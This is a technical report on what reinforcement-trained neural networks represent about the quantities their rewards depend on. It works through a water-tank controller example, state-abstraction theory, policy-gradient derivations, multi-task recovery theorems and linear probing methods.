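# What reinforcement-trained networks represent about the quantities their tasks depend on

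## Quantity, value or boundary: what a network could represent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, acts on an *environment*, which may be a video game, a robot's surroundings or a set of mathematics problems with an answer checker. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical *reward*. The environment then changes, and the cycle repeats. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over an *episode*, one run of the task from start to finish.

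Rewards differ in how much information they carry. A *binary* reward has only two values, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A *sparse* reward is zero at nearly every step and often comes only at the end, like the result of a chess game. A *dense* training signal gives feedback at most steps or in many grades. None of these signals describes the environment. A network that learns to classify photographs receives the correct label for each one, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent receives only a measure of how well the action it took turned out.

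The *value* of a situation is the expected future reward from it. If the only reward is a 1 for success or a 0 for failure at the end, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the value is the probability of success. Many algorithms estimate a separate value for each action. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally from then on. An agent that always picks the action with the highest $Q^*$ follows an optimal policy.

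In most current agents, a neural network computes the policy. The network passes an observation through hidden layers of units to choose an action. Each hidden unit computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. The pattern of hidden activations is the network's *representation* of its situation. Training shapes this representation by adjusting the connections between units to increase reward, and no programmer specifies it. If the reward depends on some quantity in the environment, such as a level, a count or a probability, it is an open question how much information about that quantity the activations will contain.

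### A tank, a gauge and a valve

One example is a controller for a water tank 100 cm deep. The water level $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere in the tank. The controller receives a reading $o$ from an imperfect gauge and must either open a valve or leave it shut. Opening the valve is right if $x$ is above a threshold $b$ of 50 cm, and leaving it shut is right otherwise. The controller receives a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, and the episode ends. It never receives $x$ or $b$ directly.

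Suppose the gauge's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Away from the ends of the tank, the chance that opening is right is

$$p = P(x > b \mid o) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{o-b}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Leaving the valve shut succeeds with probability $1-p$. The best policy is therefore to open whenever $p$ exceeds one half, which happens exactly when the reading exceeds $b$.

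The hidden activations could support this policy by encoding an estimate of the level and how reliable that estimate is. They could instead encode $p$, the chance of success for each action. Or they could encode a single bit indicating which side of the decision boundary the level is probably on.

With one gauge of fixed quality, the level estimate and $p$ are interchangeable, because every reading has its own $p$. With two gauges of different quality, different level estimates can have the same $p$. Suppose a fine gauge has a $\sigma$ of 5 cm, a coarse one has a $\sigma$ of 15 cm, and the controller knows which one it is reading. A reading of 55 on the fine gauge and a reading of 65 on the coarse gauge are both one standard deviation above the threshold, so $p$ is about 0.84 for both. A network that holds only $p$ cannot tell these readings apart. A network that holds only the bit also cannot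 distinguish them from a reading of 95 on the fine gauge, where opening is almost certainly right. Networks that hold the level estimate, only $p$ or only the bit all open the valve on the same readings and earn the same reward, so we cannot tell from the score which kind training has produced.

### Which situations a network may merge

The theory of state abstraction defines these alternatives precisely. It describes a task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to each next state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. An abstraction is a function $\phi$ that sorts the states into groups and outputs only the group. A hidden layer is such a function, because if two inputs produce identical activations in it, later layers process them identically.

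The standard ordering of abstractions comes from Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, and the same researchers restate it in a shorter paper on transfer, Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The finest of their abstractions preserves the model of the task. It may merge states $s_1$ and $s_2$ only if, for every action $a$ and every group $C$,

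$$r(s_1,a)=r(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid s_2,a).$$

Merged states thus give the same rewards and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. This relation is also called *bisimulation*. A coarser abstraction preserves the optimal action values and may merge two states whenever $Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action. The coarsest preserves only the optimal action, so it may merge any two states with the same best action, however much the stakes or the odds differ.

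What each abstraction merges in the tank example depends on whether the task involves time or noise. In the version with time, the gauge is exact and the controller decides repeatedly, while the level drifts by up to 10 cm between decisions. The valve is assumed to be too small to affect the drift. A tank at 55 cm, unlike one at 95 cm, may be below the threshold at the next decision. These two levels have different futures, and by the same reasoning so do any other two, so the model-preserving abstraction keeps every level separate. The action values depend only on which side of the threshold the level is on. With an exact gauge, the optimal controller is right at every step from every level, so the right action is always worth $1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and the wrong one $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

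| What the abstraction preserves | Exact gauge, drifting level, many decisions | Fine and coarse gauges, one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and dynamics | Every level separate | Readings with equal $p$ merged |
| Optimal action values | Two groups, above and below $b$ | Readings with equal $p$ merged |
| Optimal action only | Two groups, above and below $b$ | Two groups, $p$ above and below one half |

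A quantity can differ from its value because of time, and noise can make the value differ from the boundary. In a task with no noise and a binary reward for each decision, a network that represents values perfectly may encode at most one bit about the level, namely which side of the boundary it is on.

Walsh and colleagues list two further abstractions between the extremes. The first preserves the action values under every policy, and the second preserves the optimal action and its value but not the values of the other actions. In the one-decision tank, the second abstraction adds nothing, since the two actions' chances of success sum to one.

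A controller with noisy readings never observes the true state and has to summarise its history of observations instead. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) extend the ordering to histories. At the top is a representation sufficient to predict the next observation, which amounts to a belief state (the probability of each hidden condition given everything observed so far). Such a representation also preserves the model of rewards and of its own next state, and any representation that preserves this model also preserves the optimal action values, but neither implication holds in reverse. Standard value learning, with no added prediction task, guarantees only that the action values are preserved. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) similarly argues that a policy's memory needs to carry only the gradient of the value function, which is how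 steeply the expected reward changes as the state changes, and not the full belief.

These definitions limit merging but don't require it, so a network that copies its input into its hidden layer satisfies all of them. The theory therefore gives the minimum a network must represent to do its job, and only experiments can show whether trained networks represent more.

### Storing a policy and learning one

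A network may need more than the coarsest abstraction, even though it must finally produce only the optimal action. Jong and Stone (2005) give a small example in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, and credit the point to McCallum's 1995 thesis. In the first step of their two-step task, action A gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state where the final reward is 3 whatever the agent does. Action B gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the final reward is 1 for B and 0 for A. Choosing A first therefore gives the best total, which is 3.

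In the second step, B is an optimal choice in both states, so an optimal policy can take A and then B without distinguishing between them. But if the two second-step states are merged before learning starts, both first actions appear to lead to the same state, and B pays 1 more in the first step. The learner therefore settles on B and collects 2. The agent can still choose the best second action without telling the states apart, but it cannot learn which first action is better.

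Walsh and colleagues state that Q-learning, which estimates $Q^*$ from experience, converges to an optimal policy when the abstraction preserves the model or the optimal action values, but can converge to a suboptimal policy when it preserves only the optimal action. They add that methods which search for a policy directly may still work in that case. In their example, a family of grid worlds, the coarsest abstraction keeps only the agent's horizontal coordinate, and planning with it gives a suboptimal policy in new grids. An abstraction that preserves both the best action and its value also keeps the vertical coordinate, and planning with it succeeds.

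This problem can arise in longer tasks but not in the one-decision tank, which has no later state for credit to pass through. It is less clear how far the theorem constrains neural networks, because it concerns a grouping fixed in advance, while a network's groupings shift throughout training. A network could keep the distinctions it needs while it learns and lose them once the policy has settled, so finding that it represents only the boundary at the end of training would not contradict the theorem.

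The learning algorithm appears to affect where a network falls on this scale. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks with the same hidden layers on the same maze, one with DQN, which learns action values, and the other with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and also learns values. Both solved the maze. The DQN network had similar activations for structurally equivalent positions, which in this maze also have equal value. The PPO network had similar activations for positions that call for the same move.

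### When the threshold moves

The differences between these representations do not affect performance while the task stays fixed. They matter if the operator raises the threshold from 50 to 60 cm and training resumes with the hidden layers frozen, so that only the final layer can adapt. With an exact gauge, a network that represents the level only has to relearn the point at which to open the valve, and it can return to a perfect score. A network that represents only whether the level is above 50 cm must give the same answer for every level above 50. Its best choice is still to open, which is wrong for levels between 50 and 60, so its success rate cannot exceed 90 per cent. If the threshold rises to 80 cm instead, its best choice is to always leave the valve shut, which is right 80 per cent of the time, as often as a controller with no gauge.

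A network that holds $p$, computed for the old threshold, falls in between. With a single fine gauge, $p$ still rises with the reading, so the final layer can in principle adapt to a new threshold of 60 by moving its cut from 0.5 to about 0.98. A threshold of 80 would be harder, because the layer would have to separate readings of 75 and 85, which both give a $p$ within a millionth of 1. With two gauges, $p$ no longer contains enough information even for a threshold of 60. At that threshold, opening has a 16 per cent chance of being right after a reading of 55 on the fine gauge, and about a 63 per cent chance after a reading of 65 on the coarse gauge. The two readings now require opposite actions, but the network can't distinguish them because both give the same $p$.

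Freezing the hidden layers exaggerates the damage. If every layer can learn, the network can recover the level from its readings with more training, but until then it has no representation of the level to use.

*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines what makes a representation sufficient for a set of reward functions. A sufficient representation may merge two states only if they have the same optimal action under every reward function in the set. In the tank, each threshold defines its own reward function. With an exact gauge and a single threshold of 50, levels of 52 and 58 may be merged, but not if the set also includes a threshold of 55. If the set contains every possible threshold, no two levels may be merged, because some threshold lies between them. A controller that trains on many thresholds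 and receives the current one as an input must therefore keep the level to act optimally under all of them. Rakelly and colleagues also prove that a representation which retains as much information as possible about its own future, given the agent's actions, is sufficient for any reward function, though it also keeps predictable details that no task may ever need.

Even when the reward stays the same, a representation can fail in situations that the agent's own policy didn't produce. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. The agent earns 1 for reaching the door with the key, and in training it always starts near the key. Once it has learned to fetch the key first, being further along the corridor implies that it has the key, so the network can stop representing the key without losing reward. If the same agent then starts beside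 the door without the key, it goes straight to the door and earns nothing.

Halvagal and colleagues report that on selected Atari games, algorithms whose representations followed the structure of the environment transferred better between tasks than those whose representations followed the choice of action. This is consistent with the valve case, although the algorithms also differ in other ways that could affect transfer.

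### Present, readable and used

The phrase "the network holds the level" has so far covered three claims. The weakest is that the information is *present*: some function, however complicated, recovers the level from the activations. A stronger claim is that the information is *easily readable*, which usually means that a weighted sum of the activations gives the level. Suppose one unit carries the level multiplied by a sign that flips at random between $+1$ and $-1$, and a second unit carries the sign. Multiplying the two units gives the level exactly. But the sign is negative as often as positive, whatever the level, so every weighted sum of the two units has zero correlation with the level. A linear probe, a simple read-out fitted to frozen activations, could therefore do no better than guessing the average level every time.

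The third claim is that the network *uses* the information, meaning that a change to that part of the activations would change what the valve does. A unit might track the level perfectly but have no connection to the output. A probe would then find the level, but a causal edit, which deliberately changes the activations, would not move the valve. Such a unit does not increase reward under the old threshold, but it becomes useful when the threshold moves because the final layer needs only a new connection to it.

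*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) makes a similar separation in an experiment on agents that must steer a system whose state they cannot observe. It tests whether the same type of network can represent the hidden state when trained on the correct answers, whether a linear probe can read the state from the reward-trained agent, and whether an edit along the probe's direction changes the agent's action as a change in the true state would. High reward is not enough to settle any of these questions. In rare cases, agents scored well even though the probe failed to recover the state.

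## What a binary reward asks a network to keep

In the one-decision tank, a controller that represents only which side of the threshold the level is more likely to be on gets as much reward as one that represents the level to the millimetre. But training adjusts the network in small steps, and the average size of a step depends on how likely the action is to be right. The derivation below, which is original to this report, separates the information in these steps from the information in the policy they lead to.

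### The gradient and the optimum

Let the network's last layer produce a single number $u$, the *logit*, and let the controller open the valve with probability $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. As before, $p$ is the chance that opening is right, given the reading. The expected reward and its slope are

$$J(u)=\pi p+(1-\pi)(1-p), \qquad \frac{dJ}{du}=\pi(1-\pi)(2p-1).$$

The controller cannot compute this slope because it does not know $p$, but it can estimate the slope by acting. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, multiplies each reward by the slope of the log-probability of the action taken. If the controller opens the valve and is right, the logit rises in proportion to $1-\pi$, and if it leaves the valve shut and is right, the logit falls in proportion to $\pi$. A wrong action earns 0 and changes nothing. The two successful outcomes occur with probabilities $\pi p$ and $(1-\pi)(1-p)$,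 so the average change for a given reading is $\pi(1-\pi)(2p-1)$, which equals the slope above.

For an undecided controller with $u=0$, the average push is 0.113 when $p$ is 0.726 and 0.245 when $p$ is 0.99, so the size of the push during learning depends on $p$. But for a given $p$ the push never changes sign, so the logit grows without limit whenever $p$ exceeds one half, and the optimum depends only on the sign of $2p-1$.

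No finite training run reaches that limit. If training could adjust the logit for each reading separately and in very small steps, then after training time $T$ the logit would satisfy

$$2u+2\sinh u=(2p-1)\,T.$$

At $T=100$ the logits for the two readings are 3.64 and 4.49, so the controller opens the valve at least 97 per cent of the time in both cases. With further training, the gap between the logits settles at about 0.77 instead of closing. A probe could therefore find a graded trace of $p$ in a policy that does not need it. In a real network the readings share weights, which could enlarge or erase the trace.

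Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of action random. With weight $\alpha$, the slope becomes $\pi(1-\pi)(2p-1-\alpha u)$, which is zero at $u=(2p-1)/\alpha$, so the optimal logit now varies continuously with $p$. A classifier trained with the standard cross-entropy loss learns from the right action rather than from a reward for its own choice. Its average push is $p-\pi$, and its optimal logit is the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

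| Training objective | Optimal logit | $p=0.726$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | $+\infty$ if $p>\tfrac12$, $-\infty$ if $p<\tfrac12$ | $+\infty$ | $+\infty$ |
| Expected reward plus entropy bonus, $\alpha=0.1$ | $(2p-1)/\alpha$ | 4.52 | 9.80 |
| Cross-entropy on the right action | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 0.97 | 4.60 |

The two graded objectives differ most near certainty. When $p$ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the logit under the entropy bonus rises only from 9.80 to 9.98, while the log odds rise from 4.60 to 6.91. If the designer reduces $\alpha$ towards zero during training, the optimal logits grow without limit and the optimum becomes ungraded again.

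### Many policies with the same reward

In the tank, the optimal policy is unique unless $p$ is exactly one half, so only the hidden layers are free to vary. When several outputs count as right, the policy can vary too. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) studies this case for language models whose answers a verifier marks 1 or 0. Every distribution that puts all its probability on valid answers earns an expected reward of 1. In one of his examples, the first three of five possible answers are valid, and the model before training gives the five answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. A policy that always gives the first answer earns the same reward as one that spreads its answers over all three valid ones. Expected reward alone therefore provides no reason to move from one optimal policy to another.

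A common remedy subtracts a penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,a)$, where the KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the original model $a$. The best distribution is then unique and proportional to $a(y)\,e^{v(y)/\beta}$, where $v(y)$ is the verifier's mark for answer $y$. As $\beta$ shrinks, this distribution approaches the original model restricted to valid answers. In the example, the limiting probabilities are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The entropy bonus in the tank task is a special case of this penalty, with an original policy that opens the valve half the time.

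These results concern output probabilities, not hidden activations, but another of Dymetman's examples concerns what a network must remember. The policy writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and the sequence is valid if the third matches the first. When choosing the third symbol, the policy can see only the second, so it has no record of the one it must match. The original model produces valid sequences about 35 per cent of the time. The trained policy puts 97 per cent of its probability on the three constant sequences, 000, 111 and 222, when $\beta=0.2$, and on 000 alone when $\beta=0.1$.

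The policy succeeds by making the first symbol predictable, so it doesn't need to remember it. Any agent that can influence the quantity its reward depends on has the same option. If a controller could keep the tank full, opening the valve would always be right, and its network would not need to represent the level.

### When the network needs more than the side

If the agent cannot fix the quantity in this way, a graded representation can become necessary even though every reward is still 0 or 1. This happens when the evidence is noisy and arrives in parts. Suppose the controller takes two readings from the same gauge before it acts, and the best rule is to open the valve if their average exceeds 50. A one-bit memory of whether the first reading was above 50 would not distinguish 51 from 58. But if the second reading is 46, the averages are 48.5 and 52, so the controller should open the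 valve only if the first reading was 58. The network therefore has to hold a graded quantity between the readings, although the final choice takes only one bit. Reward-trained recurrent networks do encode accumulated evidence of this kind, as a later section describes.

Changes in the environment can make the value depend on the level even with an exact gauge. Suppose the level drifts after the controller acts, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the reward depends on where it ends up. Opening the valve then succeeds 84 per cent of the time at 55 cm and 99.9 per cent of the time at 65 cm. The best action is the same at both levels, so a network that outputs only the action may still merge them. If the controller can also decline the decision for a guaranteed reward of 0.9, it should decline at 55 cm and open the valve at 65 cm, so it can no longer treat the two levels alike. Jong and Stone's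 two-step task has the same structure, because the value of an early choice depends on the value of a later state.

Several thresholds also force the network to separate levels that a single threshold would let it merge. If the controller has to compare the level with nine thresholds at once, at 10, 20 and so on up to 90 cm, it must distinguish ten ranges of level. If it instead receives one threshold at a time as an input, it can discard the level after the layer where the threshold enters and keep only the result of the comparison.

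With an exact gauge, nine thresholds require about 3.3 bits. With a noisy gauge, they require many more, because an accurate probability for even one threshold depends on the distance to it.

### Recovering a quantity from several decisions

In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) trained feedforward networks on many noise-free classification tasks at once. The networks developed what neuroscientists call abstract representations, in which each underlying variable is encoded along its own direction and a linear read-out fitted in one region still works in another. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) extended the work to noisy evidence that arrives over time and proved when such representations must appear.

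In their setting, the hidden quantity is a vector $\mathbf{x}^*$ with $D$ components. At each step the network receives a noisy copy of it, with independent normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each component. A fixed function may scramble each copy, as long as it never sends two different copies to the same input. The network answers $N$ yes-or-no questions about whether $\mathbf{c}_i^\top\mathbf{x}^*$ exceeds $b_i$. The boundary for each question is therefore flat, with a unit-length direction $\mathbf{c}_i$ and an offset $b_i$. The theorem concerns an optimal network, one whose outputs $\hat Y_i$ are the correct probabilities of a "yes" given the evidence so far.

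The proof works backwards from the outputs. With a flat prior, the evidence after $t$ steps leaves a normal distribution over $\mathbf{x}^*$. Its centre is the average $\boldsymbol\mu$ of the unscrambled copies, and its standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt t$ in every direction. If $k_i=\mathbf{c}_i^\top\boldsymbol\mu-b_i$ is the signed distance from that centre to boundary $i$, then

$$\hat Y_i=\Phi\!\left(\frac{k_i\sqrt t}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad k_i=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt t}\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat Y_i).$$

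Each probability therefore fixes a distance. One distance confines $\boldsymbol\mu$ to a plane parallel to the boundary, and $D$ distances in independent directions fix it completely, much as distances from several masts locate a telephone. Let $\mathbf{C}$ be the matrix whose rows are the directions, and let $\mathbf{k}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ list the distances and the offsets. Then $\mathbf{C}\boldsymbol\mu=\mathbf{k}+\mathbf{b}$, and the full recovery formula is

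$$\boldsymbol\mu=\mathbf{C}^{+}(\mathbf{k}+\mathbf{b}),$$

where $\mathbf{C}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\mathbf{C}$, which gives the least-squares solution when there are more questions than components.

The theorem requires some noise ($\sigma>0$), at least as many questions as components ($N\ge D$), and boundary directions that span the whole space. Under these conditions, the network's internal state must contain $\boldsymbol\mu$, since the outputs are a function of that state. If the outputs pass through a sigmoid, a weighted sum of the activations approximately recovers each component. With many more random questions than components, the directions for different components also become nearly perpendicular.

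An example with a single threshold shows how the inversion works and how it fails. Suppose the threshold is $b=0$, with $\mu=0.3$, $\sigma=1$ and $t=4$. The remaining uncertainty is $\sigma/\sqrt t=0.5$, so the centre lies 0.6 standard deviations above the threshold and the correct output is $\Phi(0.6)=0.726$. Inverting $\Phi$ gives 0.6, and multiplying by 0.5 recovers $\mu=0.3$. If $\sigma$ is only 0.05, the centre lies 12 standard deviations above the threshold, and the correct output differs from 1 by about $2\times10^{-33}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds this output to 1, as it does for $\mu=0.4$, so the distance can't be recovered in practice even though the theorem still holds formally.

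The linear read-out is less exact than the full formula because Vafidis and colleagues replace $\Phi^{-1}$ with 0.5886 times the logit. In the example this gives 0.29 instead of 0.3, but four standard deviations from the threshold it overestimates the distance by about half, because the log odds grow faster than the distance. The sigmoid and the normal curve give almost the same probabilities there, but a small difference between probabilities close to 1 corresponds to a large difference between logits. The linear claim is therefore strongest near the boundaries.

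The experiments came close to the predicted result. Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 64 units on two-component vectors, with 20 noisy observations per trial. They froze the networks, fitted linear read-outs of $\mathbf{x}^*$ on three quadrants of the plane, and tested them on the fourth. The median $r^2$, the share of variance explained, was 0.96 in the unseen quadrant and 0.97 when the read-outs were fitted on all four. Their formula for an ideal observer gives a maximum of about 0.976 for this noise level and number of observations, so the read-outs recovered nearly all the information in the evidence. Performance was poor when there were fewer questions than components and rose once there were as many questions as components, abruptly in small problems and more gradually in larger ones.

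As the theorem predicts, the recurrent network formed a continuous two-dimensional map of $\mathbf{x}^*$ with noise but not without it. Extra noise during training made the read-outs generalise better, even though the networks then answered the training questions less accurately. These results are consistent with those of Johnston and Fusi, whose networks had no noise. A good linear map can emerge without noise if many boundaries cut the space finely enough, but only noise makes each answer depend on distance, which guarantees the map with as few as $D$ questions.

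Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026) prove a related result for quantities that take a few discrete values, such as colour or shape, in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*. Their network has a layer divided into groups, and only the most active unit in each group passes on a signal. If the network gives accurate probabilities for enough independent tasks, each group must represent exactly one hidden variable, with one unit for each of its values. The observations contain no noise, but the task outcomes are uncertain even when the hidden variables are known, so the correct answers are still probabilities rather than certainties.

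In practice, training did not always reach the solution. With five variables of five values each and 30 tasks, three of five networks solved the tasks perfectly, and those three recovered the variables. When the groups had more units than the variables had values, four of five did so. The training targets in these experiments were the exact probabilities, which provide far more information than a binary reward.

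### From classifiers to reward-trained agents

Vafidis and colleagues also trained their networks with supervision, giving them the correct answer to every question on every trial. They stress that the theorem assumes only that a network is competent at the tasks, however it was trained. But competence here means accurate probabilities, and an agent can collect the maximum reward without them.

The part of an agent that most closely matches the theorem is a value head, an extra output that predicts expected reward. If it learns by squared error from the rewards that follow each action, its best prediction for opening the valve is the average reward, $p$. In the worked example, an accurate value head outputs 0.726. Given $\sigma$ and $t$, the same inversion recovers the distance, 0.3, so the layer that feeds the value head must contain that distance.

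Many policy-gradient agents predict only the reward under their current policy, not a separate reward for each action. For a nearly optimal controller, that prediction is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, which gives the distance to the threshold but not which side $\mu$ is on. For example, the prediction is 0.726 whether $\mu$ is 0.3 or −0.3. The policy head has to supply the side, so if it shares its hidden layers with the value head, those layers must together contain the signed distance.

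This guarantee weakens in longer tasks. A value that sums many later rewards mixes many outcomes, and no general formula recovers a level from it. Squared error also gives little incentive for precision near certainty, since predicting 0.99 where the truth is 0.999 adds less than 0.0001 to the expected squared error. A value for one boundary gives distance in only one direction. If $\mathbf{x}^*$ has several components, the network may drop every combination of them that does not affect the reward.

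A deterministic policy provides no such guarantee. Its output is 0 or 1, for which $\Phi^{-1}$ is infinite, so we can recover only the side of the boundary. With several thresholds, we can recover the band but not the position within it. We can recover the distance from a policy at the optimum for an entropy bonus of known weight $\alpha$, because its logit $u$ gives $p=(1+\alpha u)/2$. In the table, a logit of 4.52 with $\alpha=0.1$ gives $p=0.726$, from which we can calculate the distance.

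Agents also tend to face their tasks one at a time. Vafidis and colleagues tested this case with a recurrent network that received two noisy inputs and a cue for the current task. One task was to decide which input was larger, and the other was to decide whether their sum exceeded zero. The network formed two one-dimensional memories in different regions of its activity, apparently one for the difference and one for the sum, and the two inputs were no longer both decodable. Although the two tasks together met the theorem's condition on boundary directions, the network never had to answer both at once, and because the cue was present throughout the trial, it could discard whatever the current task didn't need.

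### Collapse onto the boundary

Classifiers can also lose nearly all distinctions within a class. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho kept training image classifiers after the networks had fitted every training example. In the last hidden layer, the activations for all the images in a class converged on the class average, and the averages for different classes spread out at equal angles. With two classes, this leaves two points on opposite sides of their common centre. If a tank classifier collapsed completely, that layer would represent only which side of the threshold the level was on.

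The gradients above suggest that a noise-free binary reward could have a similar effect. When opening is certainly right, the push on the classifier's logit is $1-\pi$ and the average push on the reward-trained policy's logit is $\pi(1-\pi)$. Late in training $\pi$ is close to 1, so the two are almost equal. They differ greatly at the start if the policy strongly favours the wrong action. If it opens the valve 1 per cent of the time, its average push is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the classifier, because it rarely takes the rewarded action.

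Neural collapse, however, describes only the training examples, and new inputs need not fall exactly on the class averages. It also concerns only the last hidden layer, so earlier layers may still represent the level. And it arises when a network can fit every label with certainty. If the same gauge reading sometimes calls for opening the valve and sometimes for leaving it shut, the best classifier must output $p$, and the activations that feed its output must vary with $p$. This noise prevents complete collapse for the same reason that the recovery theorem depends on it.

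In *Unsupervisedly Learned Representations* (Nissani, 2020), a network with one hidden layer of 300 units learned to name handwritten digits from rewards alone. It received 1 for a right answer, −5 for a wrong one and 10 for completing a run of five right answers. Its test error was 1.98 per cent, against 2.09 per cent for a classifier of the same size trained on labels. The reward-trained network needed 880 passes through the data to reach a training error of 0.4 per cent, while the classifier needed 42.

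Nissani then asked whether an easier task would leave all ten digits decodable. A similar network learned, with about 99 per cent accuracy, to pick odd digits and skip even ones. He froze its hidden layer and trained a linear classifier on it to identify the digit. The classifier's accuracy was about 72 per cent. He concluded that the representation separated odd from even "but, apparently, not much more".

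The 72 per cent accuracy supports the weaker conclusion that the hidden layer retained a lot of information about which digit it was shown. If the layer had held only odd or even, the classifier would have had to guess among five digits and would have scored little more than 20 per cent. But a linear classifier applied directly to the pixels of these images typically reaches about 90 per cent, so the odd-or-even network had made the digits harder to identify than they were in its input. Nissani gives no figure for an untrained hidden layer, so we can't tell how much of the 72 per cent reflects learning and how much random weights would have preserved anyway.

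### How a direction forms during training

The results so far concern the end of training. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) solve the whole course of learning for a two-layer linear network that learns from examples by minimising squared error. The examples vary in two binary properties, shape and colour. Subtracting the average activation for red circles from that for red squares gives a shape direction for red objects, and the same subtraction for blue objects gives a second direction. The abstraction score $A$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if the network represents shape in the same way for both colours, and −1 if the directions are opposite.

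The final score depends on two ratios, $\nu_x$ for the inputs and $\nu_y$ for the training targets. Each compares the strength of the interaction between shape and colour, the part of the shape signal that reverses when the colour changes, with the strength of the part that stays the same. At the end of training,

$$A_\infty=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

If both ratios are 0.25, the final score is 0.6. If the targets contain no interaction, the score is 1 no matter how entangled the inputs are. When the product of the ratios is below 1, the score can rise above its final value during training before falling back to it. Smaller initial weights bring this peak closer to 1 and make it last longer, so a read-out may transfer better partway through training than at the end.

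ReLU units, which set negative activations to zero, make the final score depend less on the targets and more on the inputs. In a symmetric version of the problem with these units, interaction-free targets guarantee a score of 1 only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than the shape signal. Yang and colleagues also trained small convolutional networks on images of three-dimensional shapes. As in the theory, larger initial weights lowered the peak and deeper networks ended with higher scores.

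A value head that learns by squared error is the nearest counterpart in reinforcement learning, but its targets can shift as the policy improves, while the theory assumes they are fixed. The formula still suggests what may happen when a quantity's meaning changes with context. Suppose the tank has a second mode, in which opening the valve is correct when the level is below the threshold instead of above it. The target for opening then depends almost entirely on the interaction between level and mode, so $\nu_y$ is very large and the predicted score approaches −1.

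Such a network would represent the level along opposite directions in the two modes, so a read-out fitted in only one of them would be misleading. Yang and colleagues give an approximate formula for the error of a read-out fitted in one context and applied in another. If the two classes are four standard deviations apart in the new context, the error is about 2 per cent when the score is 1, 12 per cent when it is 0.6 and 98 per cent when it is −1. In the last case the read-out would classify nearly every high level as low, even though the level was equally easy to decode in both modes.

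## How internal variables are probed

A probe takes a network's frozen activations as input, so it can use only what the network already computes. In the tank task, a simulator can record the true level $x$ at every step, even though the controller never receives it, and the probe is trained to predict these recorded values.

### A probing study step by step

The researcher first picks a layer and a variable, such as the level, the chance $p$ that opening the valve is right, or the side of the threshold. The trained controller then runs for many new episodes while the simulator stores the activations $\mathbf{h}$ with the true value of the variable. Allchin used 60 to 150 new episodes at each of three lengths, and always probed the final version of the network instead of choosing the version on which the probe worked best.

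Next, the researcher divides the data into one part for fitting the probe and another for scoring it. All steps from an episode go in the same part, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. If the level is 62.1 cm at one step and 62.3 cm at the next, a probe fitted on the first step can score well on the second by relying on features specific to that episode. Allchin fitted the probe on 70 per cent of the episodes and scored it on the rest. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) used an 80/20 split in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*.

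A linear probe for a continuous quantity consists of weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \left(x_i-\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_i-c\right)^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 .$$

The penalty $\lambda$ discourages large weights, and the researcher must set it without looking at the test episodes. The usual score is $R^2$, the share of variance explained, which is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. For a categorical variable, logistic regression replaces least squares and accuracy replaces $R^2$.

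Accuracy is misleading when one class is much commoner than the others. Allchin therefore reports *probe recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over always guessing the commonest class:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{acc}-\text{maj}}{1-\text{maj}},$$

where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the frequency of the commonest class. If the accuracy is 0.80 and each side of the threshold accounts for half the cases, recovery is $(0.80-0.50)/(1-0.50)=0.60$. If the level is above the threshold 75 per cent of the time, the same accuracy gives a recovery of only 0.20. This matters for reinforcement learning because training changes which states an agent visits, and so changes the baseline.

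### Testing on one side of the boundary

A high overall score does not show that a network represents the level, because the side of the threshold is itself a good predictor of the level. The share of variance that the side explains is

$$R^2_{\text{side}}=\frac{f(1-f)(\mu_+-\mu_-)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(x)},$$

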